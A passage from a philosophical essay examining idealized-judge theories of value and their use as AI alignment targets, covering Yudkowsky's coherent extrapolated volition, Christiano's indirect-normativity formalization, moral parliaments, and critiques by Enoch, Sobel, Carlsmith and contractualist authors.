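They can also apply to a moral judge who considers only one act and has no stake in it. If a town must decide whether to close its religious school, Firth's observer has to vividly imagine what closing it would mean to a devout parent and what keeping it open would mean to a neighbor who thinks it harms children. If she needs some of each person's outlook to do that, she faces the same conflict as the judge who woke up remembering both lives. A model's prediction of her verdict on the bleach can be right or wrong, but its prediction about the school may be neither until someone has specified how she weighs the two outlooks.

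## The view that a specified procedure is enough

A town deciding what to do about its religious school could specify a procedure instead of asking what a fully informed observer would say. It could draw 200 residents by lot and give them all the same files. Each could spend a week with a devout family and a week with neighbors who think the school harms children. After six months of discussion, they would vote by secret ballot. None of them would know everything and some would reason badly, but the vote would have a result, so a prediction of it would be right or wrong.

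Sobel, Rosati and Baker found difficulties with a judge defined by her perfections because she has to have them all at once, whereas the steps of a procedure only have to be possible one after another. Writing down the steps also settles matters that a description of the judge leaves open. For the woman whose faith depends on whether she reads a sacred text or a critical history of it first, "what she would believe if fully informed" has no single answer, but "what she would believe after reading the history and then the text" does. Unlike omniscience, a procedure can also be tested on twenty residents over a weekend, then on more residents for longer, to see whether the vote changes.

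In a footnote, Muehlhauser and crazy88 distinguish idealized agents from extrapolated ones. An idealized agent has certain perfections, such as knowing every logical truth, no matter how it acquired those perfections. An extrapolated agent is the result of putting an actual person through particular changes or experiences, and may be far from perfect. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very powerful AI should do, relies on extrapolation.

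A machine must also be able, in principle, to carry out the steps, because only then can a machine with limited time approximate the result. That was the point of Yudkowsky's comparison with chess, where a rule for recognizing a win lets us define the value V of any position s for the player whose turn it is:

$$V(s)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if that player is checkmated}\\ 0 & \text{if the game is drawn}\\ \max_m\,[-V(s_m)] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

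Here s_m is the position after move m, and the minus sign is there because what is good for one player is bad for the other. The definition picks out the best moves even in positions nobody has reached. No computer could follow every line of play from the opening to the end, but a program can play very well by searching some moves ahead and estimating the value of the positions it finds.

Yudkowsky wanted a definition of value with the same property. He thought this was the appeal of ideal advisers, since it sounds like a machine could approximate the process of adding true beliefs to a model of how someone decides and then running the model for longer. The comparison with chess works better for the definition than for the estimates. Programmers find out that a chess program misjudges positions when it loses games, but no similar result would show that a model had misjudged what a town would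 conclude after a thousand years of argument.

### How CEV changes a person

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says that his volition is to take box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. CEV applies this idea to everyone alive. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

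Thinking faster includes thinking better. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with elaborate ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, find a simpler way and prefer it. Growing up together matters because people form their values around other people, and a person extrapolated alone would turn out differently. So the AI has to predict how people would influence one another. Yudkowsky admits this is probably intractable, though he thinks predicting a single person is no easier.

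Making us more like the people we wish we were is the change that goes furthest beyond Railton's theory, in which the judge gains only information and better reasoning. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes one day to hate nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

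This helps with Sennett's compulsive eater, whose craving persists despite any amount of information. If the eater wishes the craving would go away, the AI can discount it. But people also wish away parts of themselves that they would do better to keep. A man who grew up ashamed of loving other men may sincerely wish that he didn't love them. If the AI grants that wish first, the love disappears, and he may see no reason to miss it. If the AI first gives him more knowledge and better company, the shame may disappear instead, and he will be glad that the love remained. Yudkowsky requires the process to be "consistent under reflection", meaning it should count only the desires a person would want it to count, but either order could meet that requirement.

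### Where wishes agree and where they spread apart

Before the AI acts on an extrapolated wish, it has to consider how reliable the extrapolation is. Yudkowsky calls uncertainty about what someone would want "spread", as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. He calls self-contradiction "muddle", as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. You would accept some wishes at once and others only after years of education, and you couldn't understand the most distant ones at all.

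People's extrapolated wishes cohere when many of them strongly agree, with little muddle or spread and no strong opposition. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers. Yudkowsky says a clear, strong preference held by 10% of people might counter a slight, muddled one held by 60%.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, explains the focus on agreement with an example. Nearly everyone, however well informed, would want to stop an AI from turning them into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings. A helpful AI would prevent the first and let people choose their own toppings. There is also a political reason. People who disagree about what an AI should do might agree to have it act on what they would all want after learning more, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to let an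 experiment decide. They would then have less reason to fight over who programs the AI.

Where people's wishes diverge because they haven't yet made some decision, the AI should leave their options open. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that our distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't comprehend. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely.

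This caution makes sense for an AI with enormous power, but doing nothing can still favor one side. If the town's extrapolated wishes divide evenly over whether to close the school and the AI does nothing, the school stays open, as one side wanted. A model that predicts only coherent wishes also gives no answer to many of the questions people most want help with. It would need a way to answer "people would still disagree about this", which is different from being unsure what they would say.

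Yudkowsky intended CEV to leave such questions open to revision. He called it an "initial dynamic", a first program that works out what program people would want to replace it. Two days after writing the essay, he decided that even his rules about coherence might make the program too hard to replace, and reclassified them as rules that people might choose later. The people the program consults could therefore choose a different procedure, or no AI at all.

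### Defining value and finding it out

Muehlhauser and crazy88 answer Sobel by treating CEV for an individual as a way to find out what is good for a person, not as a definition of it. So a case where the procedure gives the wrong answer, or none, shows only that the method is limited, though it would refute a definition.

*A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, a LessWrong post, illustrates the difference with the claim that a substance is what Bob calls water if and only if he would decide that it is water, given all the time, intelligence and resources he wants. This may be true of every liquid on Earth, but it can't be what Bob means by "water". To find out whether his glass holds water, Bob needs to examine the liquid. If the claim gave the meaning of "water", he would instead have to ask what he would decide, and deciding would require asking the same question again.

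The people inside an idealization procedure are in Bob's position. If "right" meant whatever they eventually concluded, they would have nothing to examine. So the 200 residents have to discuss children, faith and freedom rather than what a ballot of 200 residents would decide. Yudkowsky makes the same point about CEV. He wants the AI to extrapolate people's actual moral thinking, and warns that we can't answer a question by consulting our volitions if we know no other way to answer it.

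If we treat the procedure as a method, we can tolerate errors in it, just as we can still use a kitchen thermometer that reads a degree too high. But we know the thermometer is off by only a degree because we can test it in melting ice and boiling water. We can test a procedure in a similar way, on questions whose answers we already know, such as whether to let someone drink bleach. If a version of CEV's output was that people had no coherent wish to avoid being killed by an AI, this would be a sign, according to Arbital, that the programmers had chosen a silly way to extrapolate.

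Such tests are sensible, but we can run them only where we need the procedure least. Passing them is also weaker evidence if the programmers keep revising the procedure until it passes. Arbital warns that after a dozen attempts at defining CEV, the version that looked right would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

The distinction is also less clear in Yudkowsky's own work. Arbital presents a companion theory on which asking what is right means asking what you would want if you were fully informed, had weighed every argument, and understood and controlled yourself perfectly. This definition doesn't imply that murder would become right if a pill made you want to commit it, because "right" refers to what your present mind would arrive at, even when you are discussing a world in which you have taken the pill. People can still be wrong about what is right. *Moral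 Error and Moral Disagreement*, another LessWrong post, illustrates this with a simple computing machine that writes about 4.6 × 10^1439 ones on its tape before halting. A person's morality could similarly be a compact specification with consequences the person has never worked out.

On this theory, both Fred and a program can misjudge what Fred would want. Muehlhauser and crazy88 give a good defence of using an imperfect program, but it doesn't apply to the definition the program is meant to approximate. If two equally good ways of extrapolating Fred lead to different wishes, Fred has no single volition that the program could be wrong about.

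### A parliament of one person's possible selves

Sobel's worry about too many voices was that a person's informed self at 20 might disagree with the informed self at 50. To combine such selves' views, Muehlhauser and crazy88 adapt the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion for handling uncertainty between moral theories, which was to imagine a parliament with delegates for each theory. In their proposal, the AI simulates many versions of one person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths. Some of these become delegates, who vote and bargain with one another.

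Suppose Campbell's 50-year-old Susan has a parliament of three delegates who must vote on two proposals. Each number is how much a delegate would gain or lose if a proposal passed.

| Delegate extrapolated from | Move abroad | Return to university |
|---|---|---|
| Susan at 20 | +9 | −2 |
| Susan at 35 | −2 | +9 |
| Susan at 50 | −2 | −2 |

If they all vote sincerely, each proposal loses by two votes to one. But the two younger Susans can agree to support each other's proposals, and then both pass. Each of them gains 9 and loses 2. Neither has to know whether her 9 means as much as the other's. This is an advantage, since Muehlhauser and crazy88 note that nobody knows how to compare such numbers, even between stages of one person's life. The oldest Susan loses both votes, and she would still lose them if each change were a −9 for her instead of a −2, as long as the other two kept their deal.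 She could try to break the deal by offering to vote for moving abroad if Susan at 20 votes against university, which would leave both her and Susan at 20 better off. So the result depends on which deals the delegates make and keep, as well as on what each of them wants.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 say that the parliament avoids three of Sobel's four objections. It gives a way to combine the voices, and because no delegate has to live many lives under amnesia, none has to judge a life through recovered memories or risk madness from the process. They also see three problems with it. No delegate has experienced every life, so some may misjudge what they are missing. If most of a person's possible lives would drive that person insane, choosing delegates at random could produce "a vote by the mad". And accurate simulations of people might themselves be people to whom we owe something.

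The answer on amnesia is convincing. The answer on too many voices works only if we don't need to know that this parliament is the right one. Muehlhauser and crazy88 say they would consider themselves better informed about what they value if they knew how their own parliaments had voted, and most people probably would. They would also learn something from a parliament with other delegates or rules. If ten such parliaments all voted for moving abroad, Susan would have good evidence for it, but if they split five to five, she would mainly learn that the question is close.

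They leave open Sobel's objection that an improved self might think the actual person better off dead. A commenter on the Arbital article suggests giving the improved self only knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources. Such a self would see the person as misinformed, not hopeless. The earlier example of an operation, which offers someone whose life is worth 3 an even chance of a life worth 5 or death, shows why this might help. An adviser who marks down every limited life by an amount m will recommend the operation only if

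$$\tfrac{1}{2}(5-m) > 3-m, \quad\text{that is, if } m > 1.$$

An adviser who looks down on our lives only slightly still gives the right advice here. So it may be safe to improve the adviser modestly even where perfecting them isn't, although less disdain is enough to make the advice wrong when the choice is closer.

### A long deliberation that nobody can run

Paul Christiano, who later proposed the approval-directed agent, tried to express a procedure of this kind mathematically in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Christiano thought he had given the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he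 didn't think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

The outline below draws on *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and on *formalizing value extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal.

1. Researchers collect detailed data D about a real person, for example by scanning their brain.
2. They define H, the simulated person, as the simplest program that reproduces D.
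3. They define T, a simulated environment in which H has unlimited computing power and can make copies of himself or simulate other people to work with.
4. H thinks for as long as he needs and then reports a result U.
5. The AI acts so as to do as well as possible by U.

In Bostrom's version, as the reading guide summarizes it, U is a value function, a rule for scoring outcomes. In the LessWrong discussion it is a single number that the AI tries to make as high as possible. H can set that number after working out how the AI would behave, much as a teacher gives a mark. If ℓ(h) is the length of a program h, then

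$$H=\arg\min_h\{\ell(h) : h \text{ reproduces } D\}, \qquad U=\text{the output of } H \text{ in } T.$$

Once someone has recorded D, chosen a programming language and written T, these two lines determine U, provided that H eventually stops and a rule breaks any ties for the shortest program. The definition of π determines its 10^1000th digit in the same way, although nobody will ever calculate that digit. U is even harder to calculate. No general method can find the shortest program that reproduces some data, because no method can always tell whether a running program will ever finish. A time limit would solve that problem in principle, but no computer could carry out the search, let alone the deliberation that follows.

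An AI can be guided by the process without running it. We can know that the product of a million odd numbers is odd without multiplying them. Likewise, an AI could conclude that a decent person with unlimited time to think would be very unlikely to favor torture, and avoid torture for that reason. The definition determines which predictions are correct, and the AI predicts as well as it can.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion showed how much that depends on the evidence the AI has. A cryptographic hash is a short code that is easy to calculate from some data but practically impossible to turn back into the data. Suppose the definition contains a hash of the brain scan instead of the scan itself, with an instruction to try every possible scan until one matches. Assuming only one does, U is as well-defined as before, but an AI that can't break the hash can't work out from the definition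 alone that U counts against torture. It would have to learn what the hash came from, perhaps by watching or asking the people who wrote the definition, which was roughly the hope expressed elsewhere in the discussion.

Other participants worried about H himself. Someone confined to a box for life to answer a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. The proposal's author replied that H could use his unlimited computing power to create a very pleasant environment and some company. But H might then amuse himself forever, or let an early choice about his surroundings alter his character. The author admitted that H's values could change in other ways. For example, H would soon realize that his situation was hypothetical, which might change his views about whether hypothetical people matter. None of this makes U less definite. If H goes mad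 and reports that suffering is wonderful, an AI that correctly predicts his report will do terrible things.

A later answer to the question *What is paul-boxing?*, evidently by Christiano, separates two ideas in the proposal. Newer methods have mostly superseded the first, which is to model a person from a record of inputs and outputs. He thinks the second is probably more important. It is to see what a person would actually do in a favorable environment, which he calls "explicit" extrapolation. His approval-directed agent needs much less explicit extrapolation, since it only estimates how an overseer would rate each action after considering it at length. The drawback, he explains in a passage quoted in the reading guide, is that such an agent plays the chess moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

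Some researchers have continued with the more ambitious approach. In *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson give a mathematical description of a scheme based on the answer a person would have given if asked a different question. One commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a LessWrong post about another design, liked Christiano's 2012 proposal because it takes fewer positions on what morality is. H can work out what morality is for himself, but whoever writes T still decides what help he gets.

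### Who chooses the procedure

Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers' choices will make a huge difference. Different starting programs might all lead to the same final one, or they might lead to different ones, each optimal by its own standard. To see how this could happen, let F(p) be the procedure that people would choose after deliberating under procedure p. A procedure endorses itself if

$$F(p)=p.$$

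A council of elders might conclude, after careful thought, that elders should decide, and an equally careful assembly of all adults might conclude that all adults should. Each procedure endorses itself, so we can't use self-endorsement to choose between them. Yudkowsky says this is acceptable as long as we end up in "a Nice Place to Live", but someone who says that is judging the results by a standard that neither procedure supplied.

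People disagree even about whom to include. CEV gives equal weight to everyone now alive, but a commenter on the Arbital article lists alternatives, such as counting everyone who has ever lived or weighting people by their present influence. Arbital answers that living people are the obvious group to agree on, and that their extrapolated wishes can include animals or the dead if that turns out to be right. This answer works if the living would choose to include animals or the dead. If they wouldn't, a different starting group might have led to a different future, and those left out would have had no say.

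The rules for bargaining matter just as much. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious fault in Bostrom's parliament. In the original version, each delegate had an equal chance of becoming dictator if negotiations failed. Suppose that 1% of people genuinely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If any other dictator would create heaven, the failure of negotiations is worth this much to an ordinary person:

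$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

A future worth nothing to ordinary people would be slightly better for them than that, so they would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for being left alone. If nothing happened when negotiations failed, the 1% could not make this threat. Both parliaments are precisely defined, and they could contain the same delegates with the same information.

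Checking the result before acting on it might catch such a disaster. Arbital suggests letting one person look at the outcome and send back only "proceed" or "stop". If ancient Greeks had built the AI, that person might have stopped it on seeing a future without glorious deaths in battle. Without that check, though, a programming error might have turned their world into paperclips. In case most people turn out to be incurably selfish, Arbital proposes giving the extrapolated wishes of those who helped build the AI a single yes-or-no vote on the result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others if they had the power. This precaution is reasonable, but it relies on the builders being better than the people they overrule.

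Some people might also refuse to take part. The commenter who liked Christiano's design points out that many people may live in social circles that make them want to protect their moral views from further reflection. If the procedure's designers respect that wish, the procedure can't improve those views. If they override it because these people would later be grateful, they have to assume that the later selves are the ones to trust. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that people may have only their present values to rely on when choosing among procedures.

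In the same 2023 note, Yudkowsky writes that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing anyways", even if they had a long time to deliberate. The Arbital article recommends building a more limited AI first and keeping CEV as something people could agree to attempt later. His main argument for CEV was always partly about fairness, since including everyone is the least objectionable thing a programmer could do. Fairness is a good reason to accept a procedure, but it isn't evidence that the procedure finds the right answer. A devout parent in the town could agree that the draw was honest, the files complete and the ballot secret, and still think the 200 residents were wrong about the school.

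## The view that an idealized judge has no authority of its own

Someone who thinks the 200 residents were wrong about the school believes there was a right answer independent of their verdict. On that view, the files, visits and months of discussion were useful because they made the residents more likely to find it. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asks what such preparation is for if the judge's verdict is what makes an answer right.

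Enoch compares the judge to a watch. You have reason to charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism before relying on it, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a neglected watch may show the wrong time. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, a weak battery couldn't make the watch wrong, so you would no longer have that reason to charge it. Enoch thinks that philosophers who say a judge's approval makes things right are in the same position. They insist that she be informed and clear-headed, but they can't say that this helps her get the answer right.

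His main targets are subjectivists, who hold that something is good for a person because the person has the right sort of desire for it. As Sobel summarizes the argument, subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to give authority to actual desires, since they want a person's good to engage that person, but a theory based on actual desires recommends the bleach. A theory based on idealized desires gives better answers, but Enoch thinks that isn't enough reason to adopt it, because people could devise any number of theories to fit the answers they already accept.

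Subjectivists can point out that we trust our desires more when we have fully imagined what we are choosing. David Lewis thought this habit supported idealized theories. Enoch replies that we have the habit because we believe, rightly or wrongly, that it helps us discover what is valuable. He exempts from this objection philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel notes that Lewis, Brandt and Railton all offered their theories as revisions of this kind. A developer could likewise present the use of a fully informed judge as a decision about what to build. But calling the judge ideal would not explain to people affected by the model why that decision was a good one.

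### Wanting the thing as it is

Sobel replies that information has a purpose even if there are no independent facts about value, because there are still facts about what the options are like. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without realizing that they would be miserable together. Sobel thinks that, in a sense, she wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would have. For the judge's desires to respond to the options as they really are, she needs what Sidgwick called a perfect forecast.

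This explains why someone might improve a judge without knowing what she will say. For example, the organizers of an ice-cream tasting can have the tasters cleanse their palates without knowing which flavor will win. Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig a theory to produce familiar answers would be unlikely to choose a judge whose opinions are so hard to discover.

The reply works well for the marriage, where the woman has a desire that rests on a mistake. It is less clear why we should count desires that a person doesn't have. The person who would love pineapple but has never wanted it has no actual desire whose object we could describe more accurately. Sobel answers that such a good needn't feel alien, since visitors to a town happily ask locals which restaurants are good. That is true, but the visitors already want a good dinner, and information about restaurants helps them get it.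 A political activist who would come to love monastic life may have no present desire that the monastery would satisfy.

Sobel's reply also depends on a kind of forecast, and he had argued in 1994 that nobody could have it. He acknowledges that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide such a forecast. A fairly good forecast may justify a fairly well-informed judge, but it gives the actual person less reason to let that judge overrule them.

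Accurate information about the options also does not explain why a moral judge should be impartial. In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen therefore thinks that Sobel has justified at most one part of a theory of a person's own good. Enoch was not persuaded either. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he returned to the fact that philosophers who think our responses create value count only some of those responses.

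Dale Dorsey argued in 2017 that both sides had overlooked the different roles idealization can play. It can replace a person's values with those of an improved self, or it can help us work out what the person already values. He thinks subjectivism itself requires us to idealize people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists assume. Suppose a woman believes that only company is good for her, but also that her solitary walks are good for her. We have to resolve the contradiction to say what she values, but we don't need the authority of a different self to do so.

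This second role avoids much of Enoch's challenge, because making sense of someone's outlook is part of finding out what it is. But a theorist can learn much less from a judge in this role. A person with contradictory beliefs could resolve the contradiction by giving up either one, and making her present outlook consistent won't reveal what she would think after ten years in a monastery.

Some subjectivists reject the appeal to an idealized self. In *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being*, Lemaire argues that only a person's actual attitudes count, though we can criticize them from within that person's own perspective. The bleach case is not a serious problem for this view, because the person's actual desires include staying alive. But the view offers less basis for claiming that pineapple would be good for someone who wants neither pineapple nor anything it would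 provide.

### Correcting reactions that cause trouble

Kauppinen draws an answer from Hume and Adam Smith that also covers morality. People who act on their first reactions get into trouble by their own standards. They quarrel, make themselves ill and choose garish wallpaper. So they learn to discount some reactions and defer to others, and an ideal point of view is the one that most reliably avoids a given kind of trouble. For avoiding conflict with other people, the best judge is informed, impartial and sympathetic. For choosing books, it is an experienced and unprejudiced critic, and for protecting one's own future, a well-informed adviser. These judges can disagree about the same person. The critic may admire a pop star who dresses wonderfully but is mean to her assistants, while the impartial judge may not.

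This seems the best reply to the watch argument. If a village agrees that the time is whatever the church clock shows, the clock can't be wrong. But the villagers still have a good reason to oil it, because a clock that sticks and then leaps forward will make them miss their appointments. That reason doesn't depend on an independent fact about the time. Similarly, people who want to live together can have a reason to prefer an impartial judge without believing that she detects moral facts.

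However, this reply may support only a judge who is informed and impartial enough to settle a quarrel, not an omniscient one, just as the villagers have no reason to buy an atomic clock. Some wrongs also cause little conflict, perhaps because the victims have learned not to complain. Kauppinen adds that moral evaluation should increase the satisfaction of people's desires, whatever those desires are. Anyone who thinks that satisfying cruel desires has no value in itself will object that this is the wrong purpose for the judge.

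In another of Kauppinen's examples, sincerely admiring Kim Jong-un would somehow save a hundred dissidents. An impartial spectator would approve of your admiring him because it would save them, but that wouldn't make him admirable. Admiration moves people to emulate the person they admire, so Kauppinen's solution is to ask whether the spectator would also want you to succeed in emulating Kim. She wouldn't, since you would then behave like a dictator.

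The same ambiguity affects a model that predicts approval. A wise judge might approve of telling a frightened patient that the operation will go well, because hearing this will help the patient sleep. The model could correctly predict that she would approve of that answer even if she doesn't believe it.

### The adviser with a brain the size of a galaxy

In a 2021 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a theory of this kind, on which something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, the person would favor it after some idealization procedure. He had treated the theory as something like his best guess about ethics, but he worries that attempts to choose the procedure are circular, that the theory leaves too much undetermined, and that it makes people passive about their own values.

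He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot that wants only paperclips. If Clippy's programmers wrote this goal in one particular place in its code, they could make Clippy much smarter and check that the goal hadn't changed. But they wouldn't need a smarter Clippy to find out what Clippy valued, because they could read the code. People's values aren't stored in one place like this. Their desires, habits and principles are tangled together, and the idealization procedure has to make coherent values out of them. Nobody can design the procedure to leave a person's true values unchanged, because on this theory the true values are whatever the procedure produces.

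An idealized judge may want very strange things. A human brain couldn't hold full information, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith the world that galaxy Joe would most like to create, in which light bounces between tiny mirrors and computes something humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious, and mentions abstract jazz. Carlsmith is more drawn to a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe gravely tells him that choosing it would be a terrible mistake.

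Carlsmith would agree if he went through the changes that produced galaxy Joe. But the right blow to the head could also give him new values, and he might then be glad it happened. His later agreement therefore doesn't show that galaxy Joe has understood something rather than gone wrong. The advice model doesn't solve this problem, because galaxy Joe already advises the actual Carlsmith.

A more ordinary example is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too can predict exactly what she would think after reading it, including that the book had opened her eyes. But she now regards it as a kind of brainwashing, and she still has to decide whether reading it belongs in her idealization procedure.

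One test for manipulation is whether the same method could have convinced her of anything. A speaker who can make an audience believe any claim is a poor guide to which claims to believe. But people also come to love whatever town they grow up in, and few of them think they were manipulated into it. The novel passes the test if it persuades readers only because of what it says about egoism. If there were a moral truth, we could ask whether the book brought readers closer to it, but the theory Carlsmith is examining rules out that question.

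### Three ways to choose the procedure

Giving a person all the facts is the obvious candidate for a procedure chosen without consulting anyone's attitudes. Carlsmith sees the appeal but finds the imagined change too extreme to carry much authority. An ant that knew everything would be something like a god, and it is hard to see why that god should decide what is good for the ant. Full information may also leave conflicts unresolved. Someone torn between loyalty and honesty could learn every fact and still be torn. Theorists therefore add empathy, vivid imagination or time for calm reflection, but the facts alone don't justify these additions.

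The choice could instead depend on the person's actual attitudes, as it partly does in CEV, where people become more like the people they wish they were. But a person's attitudes about how to reflect conflict with each other, as their other attitudes do. A wish about one's desires is also only one more attitude. Carlsmith describes Harriet, who wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't want that. Most of us would side with the wish, but a theory that gets its authority from what Harriet wants has to explain why her wish overrules her desire.

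Relying on actual attitudes also means that a person can't be wrong about the procedure. Suppose a man believes he should resolve every conflict between his principles and his feelings in favor of his principles, and then learns that this would lead him to stop caring about his friends. He could reasonably decide that he had been wrong about how to reflect. But if his present attitudes fix the procedure, he has to accept its result and stop caring about his friends.

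The remaining option is to appeal to the attitudes the person would have if he were idealized, but then we have to say how to idealize him. His idealized self's approval of the method doesn't settle this, since a council of elders can endorse rule by elders, and someone brainwashed into loving paperclips can endorse the brainwashing. Adding checks doesn't remove the difficulty, because each check is more reasoning that might need checking. If ten copies of him think for a thousand years, we can still ask why there aren't a hundred copies or a billion years. In practice, people stop when more thought isn't worth the time and effort. But if we define value by what an idealized person would want, we can't end the idealization for that reason without making value depend on how much time and effort thinking takes.

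### Choosing whom to heed

Carlsmith worries that the theory makes people passive, because someone who accepts it always treats her values as settled elsewhere. If she had full information and asked what she should do, the theory's answer would be whatever she would do with full information, so she would be waiting for her own decision. Yudkowsky's advice to people in this position was to think about the moral question itself, which is good advice while there are considerations left to weigh. Carlsmith thinks that at some point she also has to choose.

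Carlsmith concludes that we decide which of our hypothetical selves to listen to, and how much. They are possible advisers, and none of them has authority over us until we give it some. One of his friends was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, since what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to.

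Carlsmith still finds some of these advisers useful. He sometimes imagines a ghost version of himself that can travel anywhere, watch other people's lives closely and see what his actions lead to. He would be inclined to listen if it told him not to do something, partly because it is no cleverer than he is. He can also imagine the ghost making copies of itself, building institutions and exploring new kinds of minds, but he trusts its values less as its civilization becomes harder to understand. He thinks his plausible idealized selves may deserve deference where nearly all of them agree, for example that he shouldn't devote his life to eating bricks, even if they disagree about much else.

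This view fits how sensible people use advice. It explains the final choice less well, since Carlsmith himself describes that choice as creating a standard rather than being judged by an existing one. If no choice of adviser can be mistaken, it is hard to see why the altruist should worry about whether to read the novel. Carlsmith hopes to distinguish such choices from arbitrary picking but says he hasn't worked out how.

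On his view, a person may choose to heed the ghost and ignore galaxy Joe, but a company that trains a model to predict one of them makes that choice for everyone who uses the model. Users can take back some of that choice if they know which judge the model is predicting and can ask it to predict others.

### Aiming at the moral truth

Enoch is a realist, who thinks there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's responses. For a realist, a fully informed judge's verdict is good evidence of those truths, just as a well-maintained watch is good evidence of the time. The realist can also say what the altruist is worried about, since the novel may lead her towards the truth or away from it.

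In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), Enoch argues for realism partly from how people settle disagreements. When a conflict is only about preferences, he says, each side should treat its own as just one among others. If you want to see a film and your friend wants to play squash, it would be unfair to insist on the film because you prefer it. But if your friend wants to set fire to a cat, you don't have to settle the matter by tossing a coin. This is a good argument against treating moral views as mere preferences, but a weaker one against Kauppinen, whose impartial spectator condemns burning the cat and doesn't take sides about the film.

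Realists have trouble checking whether the judge is accurate. We can find out that a watch runs slow by comparing it with other clocks, and we can check those against the rotation of the Earth. To check a moral judge, we have only our own moral judgments and those of other people, who may share our mistakes. A developer can't collect a set of moral truths to train on. The nearest substitute is a collection of opinions from people who seem careful and informed, and a model trained on them will again be predicting a judge. But for the realist, her verdicts are only evidence of what is right, and other evidence can outweigh them. If she approved of torture, a realist could conclude that her judgment was faulty.

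### Standards for a job, and agreements nobody has made

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton propose a more modest target in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that an AI system should meet normative standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. People who disagree deeply about the good life can often agree about, for example, a pharmacist's duties to a customer.

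The proposal has an advantage in cases like that of Dana, who suspects her supervisor of falsifying safety readings. The standards for a good assistant can include helping people check their suspicions, admitting what it doesn't know and not ruining a third party on weak evidence. People write such standards for assistants and users who lack information, so applying them doesn't require assuming that Dana already knows what is in the logs.

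But a role can itself be bad. A debt collector can meet every accepted standard for the job and still do harm, and we need some other standard to criticize the accepted ones. Requiring everyone affected to agree is meant to prevent this. A real agreement involves no hypothetical judge, but billions of people won't meet to reach one, and an assistant constantly gets requests that no meeting discussed. Someone then has to ask what the parties would have agreed to, and whether to imagine them as better informed than they are. This brings back the hypothetical judge as a group, though it has less to decide because most of the standards can come from real agreements.

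*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), by Sydney Levine, Matija Franklin, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, explicitly uses hypothetical agreement as its standard. They start from the contractualist idea that decisions should rest on agreements that people with different goals would endorse under the right conditions. Securing real agreement on every decision would take a lot of time and resources, so they propose that an AI approximate it with shortcuts, putting in more effort where accuracy requires it. For example, a robot serving coffee can usually follow the rule that people wait their turn. But if someone at the back only wants a napkin, the robot can justify an exception by briefly considering what everyone in the line would accept.

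This is a sensible account of how an agent with limited time should reason, and it deals with the objection that ideal deliberation takes too long. But the AI's shortcuts still approximate an agreement among rational parties, and they can be accurate or inaccurate only if there is some fact about what those parties would agree to. The napkin case is easy because almost any reasonable group would give the same answer. In the religious school case, someone must first specify what the parties know, what happens if they fail to agree and whose objections count. We could limit the parties' reasoning too, by asking what ordinary residents would accept after an hour's discussion. That question is more definite, but the answer would also reflect who was most persuasive or had the least to lose by holding out.

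### Asking people which values are wiser

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, describes a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans. A language model interviewed participants about what they thought mattered in answering a few deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. Participants also judged whether a person who moved from one value to another in such a situation had become wiser. The results form what the paper calls a moral graph, in which the values are points and these judgments are arrows from a less wise value to a wiser one.

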